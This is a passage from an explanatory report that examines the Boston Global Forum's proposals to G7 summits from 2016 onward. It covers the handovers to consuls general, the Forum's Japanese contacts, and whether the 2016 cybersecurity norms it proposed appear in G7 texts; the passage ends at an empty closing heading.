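# The Boston Global Forum's G7 Summit Initiative and Its Reports to G7 Leaders

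## What is the Boston Global Forum, and how did it try to reach G7 summits?

The Boston Global Forum is a small policy forum in Boston, Massachusetts. In January 2016 it launched the BGF-G7 Summit Initiative, a programme of written proposals for the leaders of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. The reports for the summits in Japan (2016) and Italy (2017) covered cybersecurity and disinformation, and those for Canada (2018) and France (2019) covered the governance of artificial intelligence. Nearly all the records of this work come from the forum itself, so it is worth checking each one against other sources.

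Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts and 1988 Democratic presidential nominee, founded the Boston Global Forum in 2012. According to the forum, his co-founders were the Harvard professors Thomas Patterson and John Quelch, and Nguyen Anh Tuan, who had started the online newspaper VietNamNet. The forum has a sister body, the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation. In 2018 Dukakis chaired both, while Nguyen was chief executive of the forum and director of the institute. The institute says its AI World Society (AIWS) programme, which includes the reports on AI, began on 22 November 2017.

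The columnist Llewellyn King (2015), in *Birth of an Institution in Boston*, found that the Boston Global Forum had no headquarters, secretariat or paid staff. Patterson's office at Harvard's Kennedy School served as a kind of base, and the group took up one topic a year, covering security in the South and East China seas in 2014 and cybersecurity in 2015. King was friendly to the group, and its *Editorial Board* page later listed him, so he had little reason to understate its size.

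Academics supplied much of the expertise. The Boston Global Forum's *Cyber Conflict and Fake News* (2017) and the forum's 2018 and 2019 reports all list Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Nazli Choucri of MIT and David Silbersweig of Harvard as contributors. Derek Reveron of the US Naval War College contributed in 2017 and 2018, and John Savage of Brown University in 2017. The 2019 report also lists Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department. A few contributors therefore worked for G7 governments or the EU, though the forum did not present them as speaking for their employers.

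### How a G7 text comes about

The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). One member holds the presidency from January to December, sets the priorities, hosts the summit and provides the resources for the group's work. Ministers and officials meet in the months before the summit. For 2026, France planned seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups.

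The sherpas, whom the German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven* (2025) describes as the leaders' chief negotiators, negotiate the leaders' own text. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally serves as sherpa, and a department of the foreign ministry prepares the sherpas' meetings. At the summit, the leaders discuss any issues still unresolved and issue a joint declaration. An outsider who wants to get a sentence into that declaration has to reach the presidency while it is choosing its themes, or the sherpas while they are drafting.

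Recognised outsiders advise the G7 through engagement groups, which the G7 accepts as official channels for advice. The German G7 Presidency worked with seven of them in 2022, for business, non-governmental organisations, trade unions, science, think tanks, women and youth. The presidency appoints a non-governmental representative from the host country to lead each group. The group writes recommendations on the G7 agenda and gives them to the presidency before the summit. The number of groups changes from year to year. France had 13 in 2026, and AFNU (2026) lists among them groups for universities, local authorities and the rights of LGBT people. Anyone else can write to a government uninvited, but with no guarantee of being heard.

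Think7, the G7's official group for think tanks, would have suited a body like the forum, but it did not exist when the forum wrote its first two reports. On Think Tanks' *T20 & T7 Knowledge Hub* dates its creation to 2018, under Canada's presidency. As a forerunner, the Italian institute IAI hosted think tanks from the seven countries before the 2017 summit. The official route later became fairly open. Think7 solicited hundreds of policy ideas for the 2025 summit and turned them into about 20 briefs, according to CIGI's *T7 Canada Communiqué* (2025).

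There is no sign that the forum ever had recognised status of its own. The groups that the G7 Research Group listed for 2018 each represented a whole sector, as did Germany's in 2022. The forum was not one of them and did not claim to be. In its announcements, it wrote of "cooperating" with the host country. It could have taken part in Think7 as one member among many, since Think7 (2018) counted 23 university centres and think tanks without naming them, but the forum's accounts of its own conference that spring do not mention Think7. Nguyen went further in 2025, when he told the trade journalist David Weldon (2025), in *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance, Finance, Banking*, that the forum's network included "partnerships with G7 nations", though its recorded contacts with Italy, Canada and France are much more limited than that.

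### The plan of January 2016

The forum described its method in a press release of 26 January 2016 (Boston Global Forum, 2016). The work would begin with twelve one-hour online dialogues, the first on 2 February. In each, one speaker, usually a well-known scholar or a leader from government, business or technology, would present a view to about 100 participants around the world. Participants would continue the discussion by email, and an editorial board would collect their comments for the speaker. There would also be a weekly newsletter.

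On 9 May a closing conference at the Harvard University Faculty Club would select the most promising ideas, which the forum would report to the leaders meeting in Japan on 26 and 27 May. The main topic was "Strategies for Combating Cyberterrorism". The forum also announced a dialogue on Japan's role in the world, which it said it would organise with the Japanese government, and promised a similar programme with each year's host.

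The plan is quite detailed about how to gather opinions but vague about how to deliver them. The forum promised to send the proposals to "the national leaders" but named no office, sherpa or ministry that had agreed to take them. The conference on 9 May was also late, only 17 days before the summit, when the sherpas would normally have been working on the text for months.

### Three consuls general

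In practice, the forum took a simpler route than it had planned. Each spring it held a morning conference at Harvard and invited the consul general, the diplomat who heads the summit host country's consulate in Boston. It had also dealt with Japan's consul general in 2016.

On 25 April 2018, Dukakis presented that year's report to Canada's Consul General, David Alward, at the Faculty Club. The Boston Global Forum scheduled Alward's remarks on the coming summit for 8:40 and the presentation, listed as "Submit to G7-Summit", for 9:00. A talk on the report's contents was to follow at 10:00 and a general discussion at 10:30. If the morning ran to plan, participants discussed the report only after Canada's representative had received it, whereas the 2016 idea was to develop proposals from the discussion.

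The French handover was exactly a year later, on 25 April 2019, at Harvard's Loeb House. Consul General Arnaud Mentré gave a talk on the French view of AI and the summit, then received the proposals, according to the Boston Global Forum's *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative submitted to the French Government* (2019). The Boston Global Forum had set aside five minutes to present them "to the Government of France".

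The handover to Italy is doubtful. Consul General Nicola De Santis attended the conference of 25 April 2017. Kirk Hazlett (2017), in *Today's News…Who Do You Trust?*, an attendee's account on the forum's website, reported that De Santis said the proceedings would be presented for inclusion at the summit in Taormina. But Hazlett described no handover, and the finished report is dated 1 May, six days after the meeting, so De Santis could have left with a draft at most.

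The forum's own summary leaves it unclear whether the Taormina Plan reached the G7 leaders. In *BGF-G7 Summit Initiative of 2017* (2017), dated 7 June, the forum wrote that it had "successfully delivered" the plan. But the next sentence says that proposals will be sent to the leaders, although the summit had ended on 27 May. "Delivered" may only mean that someone gave a talk. The forum had used the word that way in April, when it announced in *Fake News and Preventing Cyberwar are featured discussions* (2017) that Savage and two other speakers would deliver the initiative on cyberwar at the conference.

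Italy held a formal handover that spring for a different group, Civil7, the engagement group for civil society. The foreign ministry hosted Civil7 in Rome on 20 and 21 April at a meeting meant to pass the group's recommendations to the presidency, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *The Farnesina hosts the Civil G7 and the G7 Workshop* (2017).

The Canadian and French handovers are good evidence that a diplomat of the host government received the document. The accounts come from the forum and its sister institute, but they give names, dates and places, and they agree with the agendas. A consul general in Boston does not draft G7 declarations, so for the report to influence one, someone at the consulate would have had to send it on to Ottawa or Paris, and someone on the sherpa's staff would have had to read it and find it useful. None of the forum's accounts mentions either step.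 Think7 had a much more direct route in 2018, when its members presented their recommendations at a working session with all the leaders' sherpas, according to Brittaney Warren (2018), in *T7 Recommendations Realized in the 2018 G7 Charlevoix Commitments*.

### Telling uptake from similarity

The forum needed uptake as well as access, meaning that a proposal would appear in a G7 text or action because the forum had made it. A declaration can also resemble a proposal because both draw on ideas already shared across the field. Three questions help distinguish uptake from resemblance: whether the proposal arrived before the G7 had settled its text, whether the text contains something distinctive to the proposal, and whether any G7 source credits the proposal.

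A report's timing can show that it came too late for the G7 to use, but not that the G7 used it. The forum's 2017 report is dated 25 days before the Taormina summit, when negotiations were well under way. In an account published by Twiplomacy, the presidency's communications team recalled a "long and sensitive negotiating process" and about 70 articles posted between February and the end of May. The 2018 report reached Alward 44 days before the leaders met, and Mentré had the 2019 proposals about four months before the Biarritz summit, the longest lead time of the three. A late proposal can still be adopted, since the leaders issue nothing until the summit, but it has to be added to a draft that seven governments and the EU have already been arguing over.

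Distinctiveness takes more work to judge, as shown by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has followed the summits since 1987. Its analysts compare outside recommendations with leaders' commitments and score each recommendation +1 for a full match, 0 for a partial match and −1 for no match. Warren used this method on the 17 recommendations that Think7 gave the sherpas in 2018 and found seven partial matches and no full ones.

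A partial match can be loose. Think7 had asked for a public data security strategy covering elections, weapons of mass destruction and the sharing of records between governments. The leaders did not adopt one, but they did agree on a mechanism for responding to foreign threats to democracy, which Warren counted towards a partial match.

High scores can also mislead. In *G7 Taormina Recommendations Realized Report*, Meredith Williams (2018) checked 66 recommendations from a book the group published on the eve of the 2017 summit and found 37 of them in the leaders' commitments. But the contributors included Paolo Gentiloni, Italy's prime minister and the summit's host, who scored five out of five, and his finance minister, who scored six out of six. Gentiloni's score is not evidence that the book influenced the summit, because he was recommending his own agenda. Another Italian minister's remark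 that effective policies are needed to enforce cybersecurity counted as a full match, though almost any text on the subject would satisfy it.

Warren proposed further checks that deal with much of this. The checks are whether the same source had made the recommendation before, whether other groups asked for the same thing, and whether the recommendation largely repeated a commitment from an earlier summit, which would mean that the summit had influenced the recommendation. If a proposal passes these checks, such as one for a new institution with an unusual name or a peculiar set of categories, one can look for traces of it in the G7's text.

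Credit is the strongest evidence of the three, provided it comes from a G7 source such as a declaration, a sherpa's account or a ministry's letter. A lack of credit proves less, because a negotiator can borrow a phrase without saying where it came from.

Even a recognised group with direct access to the presidency can struggle to meet this standard. After the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Alignment of G7 Joint Statements with B7 Recommendations* (2025) compared recommendations from Business7, the engagement group for business, with G7 commitments on critical minerals and AI, and claimed "clear uptake". The Chamber was assessing its own work, since it chaired Business7 that year, according to the group's communiqué, B7 (2025).

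Some of the pairs share a subject but little else. Business7 wanted a G7 secretariat for the security of critical minerals, while the matching commitment is to coordinate responses to market disruption. In other pairs, the G7 may have influenced Business7 instead. The recommendation to use more AI in government refers to a toolkit that the G7 already had, and where Business7 asked for action on cross-border data flows, the leaders, in the Chamber's own summary, "reiterate" a principle. The communiqué came out before the summit, which supports the Chamber's case, but the Chamber quoted no G7 official who credited Business7 with any of the sixteen commitments in its tables.

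## Which Japanese officials did the forum deal with, and what can be confirmed?

The forum said it gave reports to Canada and France, but it claimed more involvement from Japan. It said that Japanese officials helped prepare the 2016 proposals and that a consul general passed them to the summit's planners. An outside source partly confirms that the forum met Japanese representatives in May 2016. The forum is the only source for the rest of its 2016 account, and the strongest evidence of its contact with the Japanese government dates from 2023.

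### The award to Shinzo Abe

On 12 December 2015, six weeks before it announced the G7 initiative, the forum gave Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, its World Leader in Cybersecurity Award. Abe was about to host the G7. In *Remarks by Governor Michael Dukakis honoring Prime Minister Shinzo Abe*, Dukakis (2015) said that Abe had made cybersecurity a priority with the summit and the Tokyo Olympics in mind, and praised Japan's new cybersecurity strategy. Tsutomu Himeno, the Japanese consul general in Boston, thanked the forum on Abe's behalf.

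Abe also sent a message for the forum's cybersecurity day. The Boston Global Forum (2015) said it received the message at an event at the America-Japan Society in Tokyo. The full text is in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Japanese Prime Minister to be honored*. Abe called the award a great honour and welcomed the forum's work to raise awareness. He mentioned the coming summit only as an event that Japan had to protect from cyberattack, and he did not ask for proposals or promise to consider any.

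There is little outside evidence for the award. Searches found no mention of it by the prime minister's office. *PM Dung named in honour at Global Cybersecurity Day* (2015), from Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, closely follows the forum's own announcement. Sanae Takaichi, who won a different prize from the forum in 2023 and became prime minister in 2025, lists Abe on her website as a past winner. But she calls his prize the Peace and Security Award, a name the forum later used for it, so she was probably working from the forum's list. Abe kept up his connection with the forum after leaving office. John Cabot University's *JCU Institute of Future and Innovation Studies Joins High-Level Global AI Initiative* names him among the presenters at a later cybersecurity day, where the institute's director also spoke.

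The forum has honoured other G7 leaders in the same way. Angela Merkel of Germany won a prize alongside Abe in 2015, and the forum held a ceremony for Emmanuel Macron of France at Harvard in November 2024. John Cabot University also lists Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as a recipient. The forum picks the winners, so an award shows that it admires a leader. A reply shows that the forum can reach the leader's office, but a leader can accept an award without reading any of the forum's proposals.

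### "Cooperation" with the Japanese government

In *Governor Michael Dukakis' letter introducing the BGF's 2016 initiatives*, Dukakis (2016) wrote on 24 January that the forum "will cooperate with the Japanese government". In April, the Boston Global Forum's *BGF-G7 Summit Initiative hosts conference in Tokyo* (2016) described the initiative as "a collaboration with the Japanese government". In another notice that month, the Boston Global Forum (2016) wrote that its experts had developed their recommendations "in cooperation with Japanese officials". None of the three names a ministry that agreed to cooperate or an official who worked on a draft.

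The fullest account of the drafting comes from Brown University's computer science department, where John Savage taught. In *John Savage's Recommendations For Securing Cyberspace Have Been Presented*, Polhemus (2016), the department's outreach specialist, wrote that Nguyen asked Savage in February to prepare an agenda for the summit. Savage then turned his presentation into a formal proposal with others affiliated with the forum. Polhemus mentioned no Japanese official at this stage, so the claim of joint drafting relies on the forum's own account.

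The forum met well-connected people in Japan. On 28 March, Nguyen and Nobue Mita, the forum's representative there, held a conference in Tokyo to announce the initiative. Ichiro Fujisaki, a former ambassador to the United States, moderated a discussion of Chinese military activity, North Korea and, at some length, Donald Trump. The Boston Global Forum's *The BGF-G7 Summit Initiative gets rolling in Tokyo* (2016) names professors, retired ambassadors, an adviser to Abe, a security consultant and a ruling-party politician among the guests, but no serving ministry official.

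The Boston Global Forum's *Live on April 18th* (2016) announced an online dialogue on Japan's role in the world with Yasuhisa Kawamura, a serving Japanese official. The forum billed him as Abe's chief spokesman, but the career history it printed shows that he was the foreign ministry's press secretary. The forum moved the talk by four days because of an urgent meeting between Japanese and Russian diplomats, according to its *Japanese government spokesman speaks on G7 Summit issues* (2016). This suggests real contact with the ministry, but explaining Japan's policies to foreigners was Kawamura's job. The forum advertised a talk with questions from listeners, not help with writing proposals.

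### The conference of 9 May 2016

The closing conference took place at the Harvard University Faculty Club, with some participants online. Much of it dealt with the forum's proposed code of conduct for cyberspace, and the rest with other summit themes, especially Japan's concerns about North Korea and China. The Boston Global Forum's *BGF-G7 Summit Initiative Conference presents final proposals* (2016) lists 21 speakers, seven of them Japanese. José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, called for binding agreements on cybersecurity under international law. Tomomi Inada, the ruling party's policy chief, said that China's military budget was 3.6 times Japan's and that cyberspace needed the rule of law.

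The forum called Inada "a high official" in her party and presented her alongside diplomats and advisers, so readers could easily overestimate how much of the Japanese government took part. The table lists the positions of these seven speakers and of Kawamura, who spoke only in April.

| Person | Position in spring 2016 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Tsutomu Himeno | Consul general in Boston | Serving diplomat |
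| Yasuhisa Kawamura | Press secretary, foreign ministry | Serving official |
| Koichi Hamada | Special adviser to Prime Minister Abe | Adviser |
| Tomomi Inada | Chair of the Liberal Democratic Party's Policy Research Council and member of parliament | Party figure |
| Ichiro Fujisaki | President of the America-Japan Society, former ambassador to the United States | Retired diplomat |
| Shunji Yanai | Former ambassador to the United States | Retired diplomat |
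| Eisuke Sakakibara | Professor, former vice minister of finance | Former official |
| Fumiaki Kubo | Professor at the University of Tokyo | Academic |

Himeno was therefore the only serving diplomat or ministry official among the Japanese speakers on 9 May. Hamada had access to Abe, but his subject was the economy, and most of the forum's recommendations were about cybersecurity. Inada had influence over her party's policy but did not negotiate for Japan at the G7. Fujisaki had left Washington in 2012, according to the Boston Global Forum.

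The only outside confirmation of the meeting is a post of 12 May, in which Polhemus wrote that the forum had met "representatives of the Japanese government" by teleconference to discuss its proposals. The headline contained the stronger claim that Savage's recommendations "have been presented to the Japanese government". Polhemus did not name the representatives, who may have been people such as Inada and Hamada. A university writer could easily describe them as the government.

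The post is also less independent than it appears. Savage was the lead author of the proposal, and Polhemus (2016) had noted in February, in *John Savage Addresses The Boston Global Forum On The G7 Cybersecurity Agenda*, that he sat on the forum's G7 committee. Polhemus was publicising a colleague's work and probably heard about the meeting from him. The post is still good evidence that the conference took place and that people in Japan joined it, since Brown published the news within three days and linked to a video. It shows little about how senior those people were or whether they spoke on anyone else's behalf.

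### What happened to the documents

At the conference, Dukakis gave Himeno the final recommendations. The forum says Himeno called the initiative very useful for preparing the leaders' agenda. Only the forum reports the handover, but it gives a name, date and place, as it later did for Canada and France.

The forum also lists Himeno as a member of the committee that issued the recommendations, so he received a report from a group to which he belonged. His membership may be what the forum meant by working with Japanese officials, because he is the only serving official it names on the committee. The forum does not describe him drafting or commenting on anything, and his membership could have been honorary, but if he did help with the report, he was partly praising his own work.

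The most important claim about the forum's influence is that Himeno "has forwarded them to the summit planners". The forum published this sentence on 15 May, 11 days before the leaders met, and repeated it in its *Remark at the BGF-G7 Summit Initiative Conference* (2016). The claim is plausible because consulates routinely send papers home. But the forum gave no recipient, office or date of dispatch, and nobody else appears to have mentioned the transfer, so it can't be traced beyond the forum's own statement.

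The Consulate General of Japan in Boston publicised some of Himeno's engagements. Its *Reception for Junior-high and High School Students in New England* (2016) covers an event he hosted two days before the handover, and its *Consul General Himeno Visits Massachusetts State House* (2016) covers one a month after it. Searches in English and Japanese found no consulate entry for the conference on 9 May. That is only weak evidence against the forum's account, since consulates do not post every meeting and old web pages disappear.

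The forum soon lost its main contact. In *Departure greetings from Consul General Himeno*, Himeno (2016) said goodbye on 16 June, less than six weeks after the handover. Tokyo had not yet named his successor, and his deputy took over in the meantime.

### The Shinzo Abe Initiative

The forum built a more lasting connection with Japan after Abe's death. *The Shinzo Abe Initiative 2nd Conference* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2023) dates the founding of the forum's Shinzo Abe Initiative for Peace and Security to 10 July 2022, two days after his assassination. In January 2023 the forum named Yasuhide Nakayama, a former state minister for foreign affairs, as the initiative's coordinator.

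The initiative held its second conference in Tokyo on 5 April 2023, about six weeks before Japan hosted the G7 in Hiroshima. The Boston Global Forum's *The Shinzo Abe Initiative 2nd Conference* (2023) lists three serving officials on the programme: Foreign Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi, Digital Minister Taro Kono and Kotaro Suzuki, the consul general in Boston. The forum had previously listed Kono as a speaker when he was defence minister.

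The foreign ministry confirms Hayashi's part. It posted his speech in English, as *Video Message by the Japanese Minister for Foreign Affairs HAYASHI Yoshimasa*, and in Japanese, as *ボストン・グローバル・フォーラム（ＢＧＦ）における林大臣ビデオメッセージ*. English and Japanese searches aimed at the foreign ministry, the prime minister's office and the Boston consulate found no other Japanese government record of the forum.

Hayashi thanked the forum for inviting him, honoured Abe and set out Japan's existing policy. He wanted the United States to return to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and he promised to work on common rules for data. He noted that Japan held the G7 presidency that year. He did not mention any proposal the forum had made in 2016 or later. Choucri and colleagues proposed ambitious ideas for the same conference, including a virtual Silicon Valley called the Global Enlightenment Mountain and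 a common market of the United States, Japan, Europe and India, but Hayashi mentioned neither in his message.

Such speeches often have this limit as evidence. A minister who records a video has accepted an invitation, but staff can write the text from what the ministry already says elsewhere. The speech would count as evidence of adoption only if it committed the government to something that came from the forum.

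Takaichi's contacts with the forum are warmer but have the same limit. Takaichi (2023), in *「World Leader in AIWS Award 2023」受賞者御礼スピーチ*, confirms on her website that she received the award on 26 April 2023, while she was minister for economic security and for science and technology. She sent a video because parliament was sitting. She recalled supporting Dukakis's 1988 presidential campaign while working for a Democratic congresswoman in Washington, which gives her a personal reason to be friendly to the forum. She also described Japan's economic security law and said that the government needed a new AI strategy in response to generative AI, but she did not credit the forum with either.

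In another message, *Sanae Takaichi's speech at the 3rd Shinzo Abe Initiative Conference*, Takaichi (2024) thanked Nguyen and his colleagues for their "significant contributions over the years" but did not say what they were. A month later, Nakayama (2024), the forum's own coordinator, said in *AIWS and Japan* that he looked forward to "proposing concrete collaboration initiatives" with AIWS. His wording suggests that the collaboration with the Japanese government announced in 2016 had not yet produced much.

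The fourth conference, in Tokyo on 28 March 2025, adopted what the forum called the Tokyo Accord, on using AI and finance platforms to provide public services around the clock. The forum's *Honoring Abe’s Vision* lists Minoru Kiuchi, the minister of state for science and technology policy, and Takehiro Kano, Japan's ambassador to UNESCO, among the speakers. Its *Recognition of the History of the “Tokyo Accord for Government 24/7”* (2025) credits their expertise with helping to reach a consensus. It does not say that Japan signed the accord, and a minister's presence at a private conference does not bind a government to its conclusions.

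### The report to Prime Minister Takaichi

The forum quickly claimed a connection with Takaichi's rise. On 5 October 2025, the Boston Global Forum's *Sanae Takaichi Makes History as Japan’s First Female Prime Minister* (2025) announced that she had become prime minister. She had only won the leadership of her party the day before, and she took office on 21 October. That day, Dukakis and Nguyen (2025), in *Congratulatory Letter to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi*, offered to help make Japan a pioneer of "AIWS Government 24/7", the forum's plan for public services run with AI. They praised a statement on the plan that they said she had delivered at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. The forum's 5 October announcement had described it only as a statement to the forum's own event there.

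Nakayama's position makes it even harder to distinguish the party, the government and the forum. By May 2026 he held a ruling-party post dealing with the Global South and represented the forum in Japan and Taiwan, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Yasuhide Nakayama to Lead Efforts Advancing AIWS Trust Infrastructure* (2026). Nguyen had spoken at the party's headquarters that March. In *Commitments to Accompany and Implement AIWS Trust Infrastructure and Lumina*, Nakayama (2026) told a forum conference that he was attending "in two roles".

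On 12 June he spoke at the forum's conference at Interop Tokyo, a technology fair. The Boston Global Forum's *Japan Must Lead the Building of Trust Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) reported his view that Japan was ready to lead the building of "trust infrastructure", the forum's term for institutions and standards that would make AI trustworthy. The forum's *The Tokyo Compact Officially Proclaimed at Interop Tokyo 2026* (2026) reported that he also proclaimed the Tokyo Compact, its charter for this work. He was a member of parliament and a former state minister, but the forum identified no current government post that would have allowed him to commit Japan.

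Later that month, the forum addressed a report on the conference, *Japan's Leadership in Building Trust Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), to Takaichi. It says that Japan "publicly affirmed its readiness" to help lead, and cites Nakayama's remarks as evidence. The forum was thus telling the prime minister that a statement by its own representative was Japan's position. Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, was more cautious at the same conference. According to the forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), he called for global rules that included China and pointed to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process as one of Japan's contributions.

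The report closes by seeking "continued cooperation" with leaders in Japan, the United States and partner countries on the forum's standards and ratings for AI. Its cover has the words "submitted to", but the forum did not say who delivered it or whether Takaichi's office acknowledged it. Web and news searches found no reply. The report appeared on the forum's website on June 21, 2026, and the searches covered the forum's own postings only up to late June, so a later reply could exist.

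## What did the forum propose on cybersecurity in 2016 and 2017, and did the G7 adopt it?

The short paper that Dukakis handed to Himeno on 9 May 2016 contained six requests to the G7 leaders. Some of its ideas appear in the declaration the leaders issued 18 days later, but G7 governments had already agreed to nearly all of those, either among themselves or in the G20, the larger group that includes China and Russia. The leaders did not adopt the ideas that were the forum's own.

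### The six requests

Savage, Dukakis and colleagues (2016), in *Securing Cyberspace and the G7 Agenda*, asked the leaders to:

1. Encourage all countries to adopt the G20's 2015 cybersecurity norms under the name "Ise-Shima Norms".
2. Endorse efforts to improve ethical behaviour online, such as a citizenship education programme at UCLA and the forum's own ethics code.
3. Bring technology vendors into discussions of how states should behave.
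4. Set up national and international centres and mechanisms to reduce the risk of cyber conflict.
5. Encourage national cybersecurity experts to publicise their best security practices.
6. Give academic and industry experts an equal part in making policy on cyberspace technologies.

In cybersecurity, a norm is a voluntary rule for governments. A state that breaks one violates no treaty, although others can criticise it.

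The paper uses the name "Ise-Shima Norms" in two ways. In the first request, the name is a new label for the G20 norms. In an appendix, it covers a much longer list that adds rules from Microsoft and the forum's ethics code, along with advice on protecting infrastructure and helping developing countries.

### What the forum borrowed

The core of the list comes from governments. In July 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with members from 20 countries, recommended eleven norms. Under these norms, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use the state's own territory for wrongful cyber acts. States should also help one another when attacked and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. That November the G20 (2015) endorsed these norms at its summit in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed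 that international law applies to what states do online, and added a rule against stealing business secrets.

Microsoft had published its six proposals in January 2015. It wanted governments to stop planting hidden weaknesses in commercial products and to report the flaws they found to vendors instead of hoarding them. It also asked governments to develop only cyber weapons that were limited, precise and not reusable, and to prevent such weapons from spreading. The last two proposals asked them to avoid offensive operations that could cause mass damage and to help companies respond to attacks.

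The ethics code was the forum's own work. Nguyen conceived the first version, which Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues published in September 2015 as *The Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC)*. It has separate lists for ordinary users, policymakers, engineers, businesses and educators. Under the code, users should be honest and check information before passing it on. Policymakers should not spy on anyone "at any level" or support any form of cyber war.

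Savage and colleagues took only three rules from the code. Countries should not adopt policies harmful to cyberspace, unlawfully take private parties' assets or confidential information, or use cyberspace to wrongly damage anyone's reputation. They left out the code's ban on all spying, which made the rules easier for a government with an intelligence service to accept.

Apart from the code and the name, the most original request was for the centres. Savage and colleagues wanted one in every country with an offensive cyber capability, with secure links to the others, so that the operators would know each other before a crisis and could judge one another's intentions. They acknowledged that the GGE had already raised the issue. The GGE had also encouraged states to share their best security practices, which is close to the fifth request. Savage and colleagues illustrated that request with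 a January 2016 talk by Rob Joyce, who ran a hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, on how to defend against units like his.

Savage and colleagues openly borrowed existing norms, arguing that governments had already worked out reasonable ones and that the task now was to win over countries that had not taken part. Five of the seven G7 countries, all except Canada and Italy, had experts in the GGE, and all seven belong to the G20. The first request therefore asked the leaders to promote rules that their governments had already accepted, which makes the forum's influence hard to detect.

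### What the leaders agreed

The G7 (2016) addressed cybersecurity in one long paragraph of the Ise-Shima Leaders' Declaration and in an annex, the G7 Principles and Actions on Cyber. The table compares the six requests with these two texts.

| The forum's request | The G7's texts | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the G20 and GGE norms as the Ise-Shima Norms | Call on all states to follow the GGE report, without using the name | Substance only |
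| Endorse the ethics code and similar projects | Nothing on the code or the UCLA programme | None |
| Involve vendors in discussions of norms | Support for working with business on security, but no role for vendors in setting norms | Weak |
| Create centres to reduce the risk of cyber conflict | Support for confidence-building measures and cooperation among emergency response teams; a new G7 working group | Partial |
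| Publicise best security practices | Promises to share information about threats and raise awareness | Weak |
| Give technical experts an equal part in policy | Support for "full and active participation" by the technical community and others in internet governance | Partial |

The working group is the closest the G7 came to creating the centres the forum proposed. It could count as one of the "mechanisms" in the fourth request, but its purpose was to coordinate policy among the seven governments. The forum wanted permanent offices that could contact one another during an attack, even if their states were rivals.

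The G7 did use the summit's name elsewhere in the declaration, for principles on infrastructure and a "vision" for global health. By 2018 it was also calling the working group the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, according to a G7 chair's report (2018). The G7 was evidently willing to name things after its summits, so it could easily have adopted the forum's label.

The annex largely left out Microsoft's proposals on restraint. It sets no limits on developing cyber weapons, and it affirms that a cyberattack can amount to an armed attack and that states may then defend themselves. The leaders addressed two of the company's other concerns, hidden functions in products and the reporting of flaws, indirectly by endorsing the GGE report, which deals with both.

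The forum and the G7 both referred to peacetime norms, but this is weak evidence that the forum influenced the leaders. The leaders promoted norms of behaviour "during peacetime", a limit that the GGE's recommendations lacked, as Paul Meyer pointed out a week after the summit in the ICT4Peace Foundation's *The G7 and Cyberspace*. Savage and colleagues had mentioned norms for "peacetime use" only in passing, to describe what governments had already negotiated, and did not ask the G7 to add the limit.

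### The sentence on stolen business secrets

The G7's rule against commercial cyber theft closely matches the forum's, but this does not by itself show that the G7 adopted the forum's proposal, because a similar rule already existed. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property to give its businesses a competitive advantage, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

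Two months later the G20 made this a general rule that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for such a purpose. (ICT is information and communications technology.) President Obama said the United States had drafted the G20's norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. In *Cyber Sections of the Latest G20 Leaders' Communiqué*, Poplin (2015) read the passage as aimed specifically at Chinese commercial espionage.

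Savage and colleagues included a shortened version in their list of norms and reprinted the G20's full sentence in an appendix. The G7 then used the sentence twice. The annex follows the G20's wording exactly. The declaration has the phrase "conduct or knowingly support". The word "knowingly" is in neither the G20's wording nor the forum's, but it does appear in the agreement between the United States and China. Both times the G7 began with "reaffirm", presenting the rule as one its members had stated before.

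The G7's texts match the forum's paper almost word for word, but it is much more likely that both drew on the G20 text than that the leaders copied the paper. The forum was also not the first outside group to associate itself with this part of the G20 text. TEPAV, a Turkish think tank, coordinated the T20, the G20's official group for think tanks. TEPAV's *The T20's recommendations were included in the G20 2015 Leaders Communique* (2015) cited the cybersecurity passage as one of the group's successes.

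### What ministers had already agreed

The forum was still finishing its paper on 7 May, when it retrieved several of the documents it cites. By then G7 ministers had published much of the wording the leaders would use.

The foreign ministers met in Hiroshima on 10 and 11 April. The G7's *Joint Communiqué* (2016) stated that existing international law applies in cyberspace, welcomed the GGE report and called on all states to be guided by it. The leaders repeated that call almost exactly in May. The G7 had therefore granted the forum's first request in substance, though not in name, four weeks before receiving it. The ministers also backed a role for business, civil society and technical experts in internet governance, so the partial match with the forum's sixth request has an earlier source too.

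The G7 ICT ministers (2016) followed on 29 and 30 April with a declaration on privacy, open data flows and security. It came after "months of preparatory work", according to CircleID's *Reflections on the G7 ICT Ministers Meeting in Japan* (2016). Energy and finance ministers also discussed cybersecurity that May. The security company Palo Alto Networks listed all these meetings in *In 2016, G7 Makes Cybersecurity a Priority and Paves the Way* (2016) and thought that Japan, as host, had played an important part in the emphasis on cybersecurity.

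Any influence the forum had is most likely to show in the three things the leaders added after April. But the sentence on stolen business secrets came from the G20, the passage on armed attack and self-defence was not in the forum's requests, and the working group only loosely resembles the centres.

Officials could have come across some of the forum's ideas before the ministers met. Savage gave an online talk for the initiative on 22 February, and the Boston Global Forum published a list of priorities for the summit on 7 March, including stronger action against cyberterrorism. But the GGE and the G20 had published their norms in 2015, so the forum would not be the source of those rules even if officials had seen its ideas early.

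### What the forum claimed

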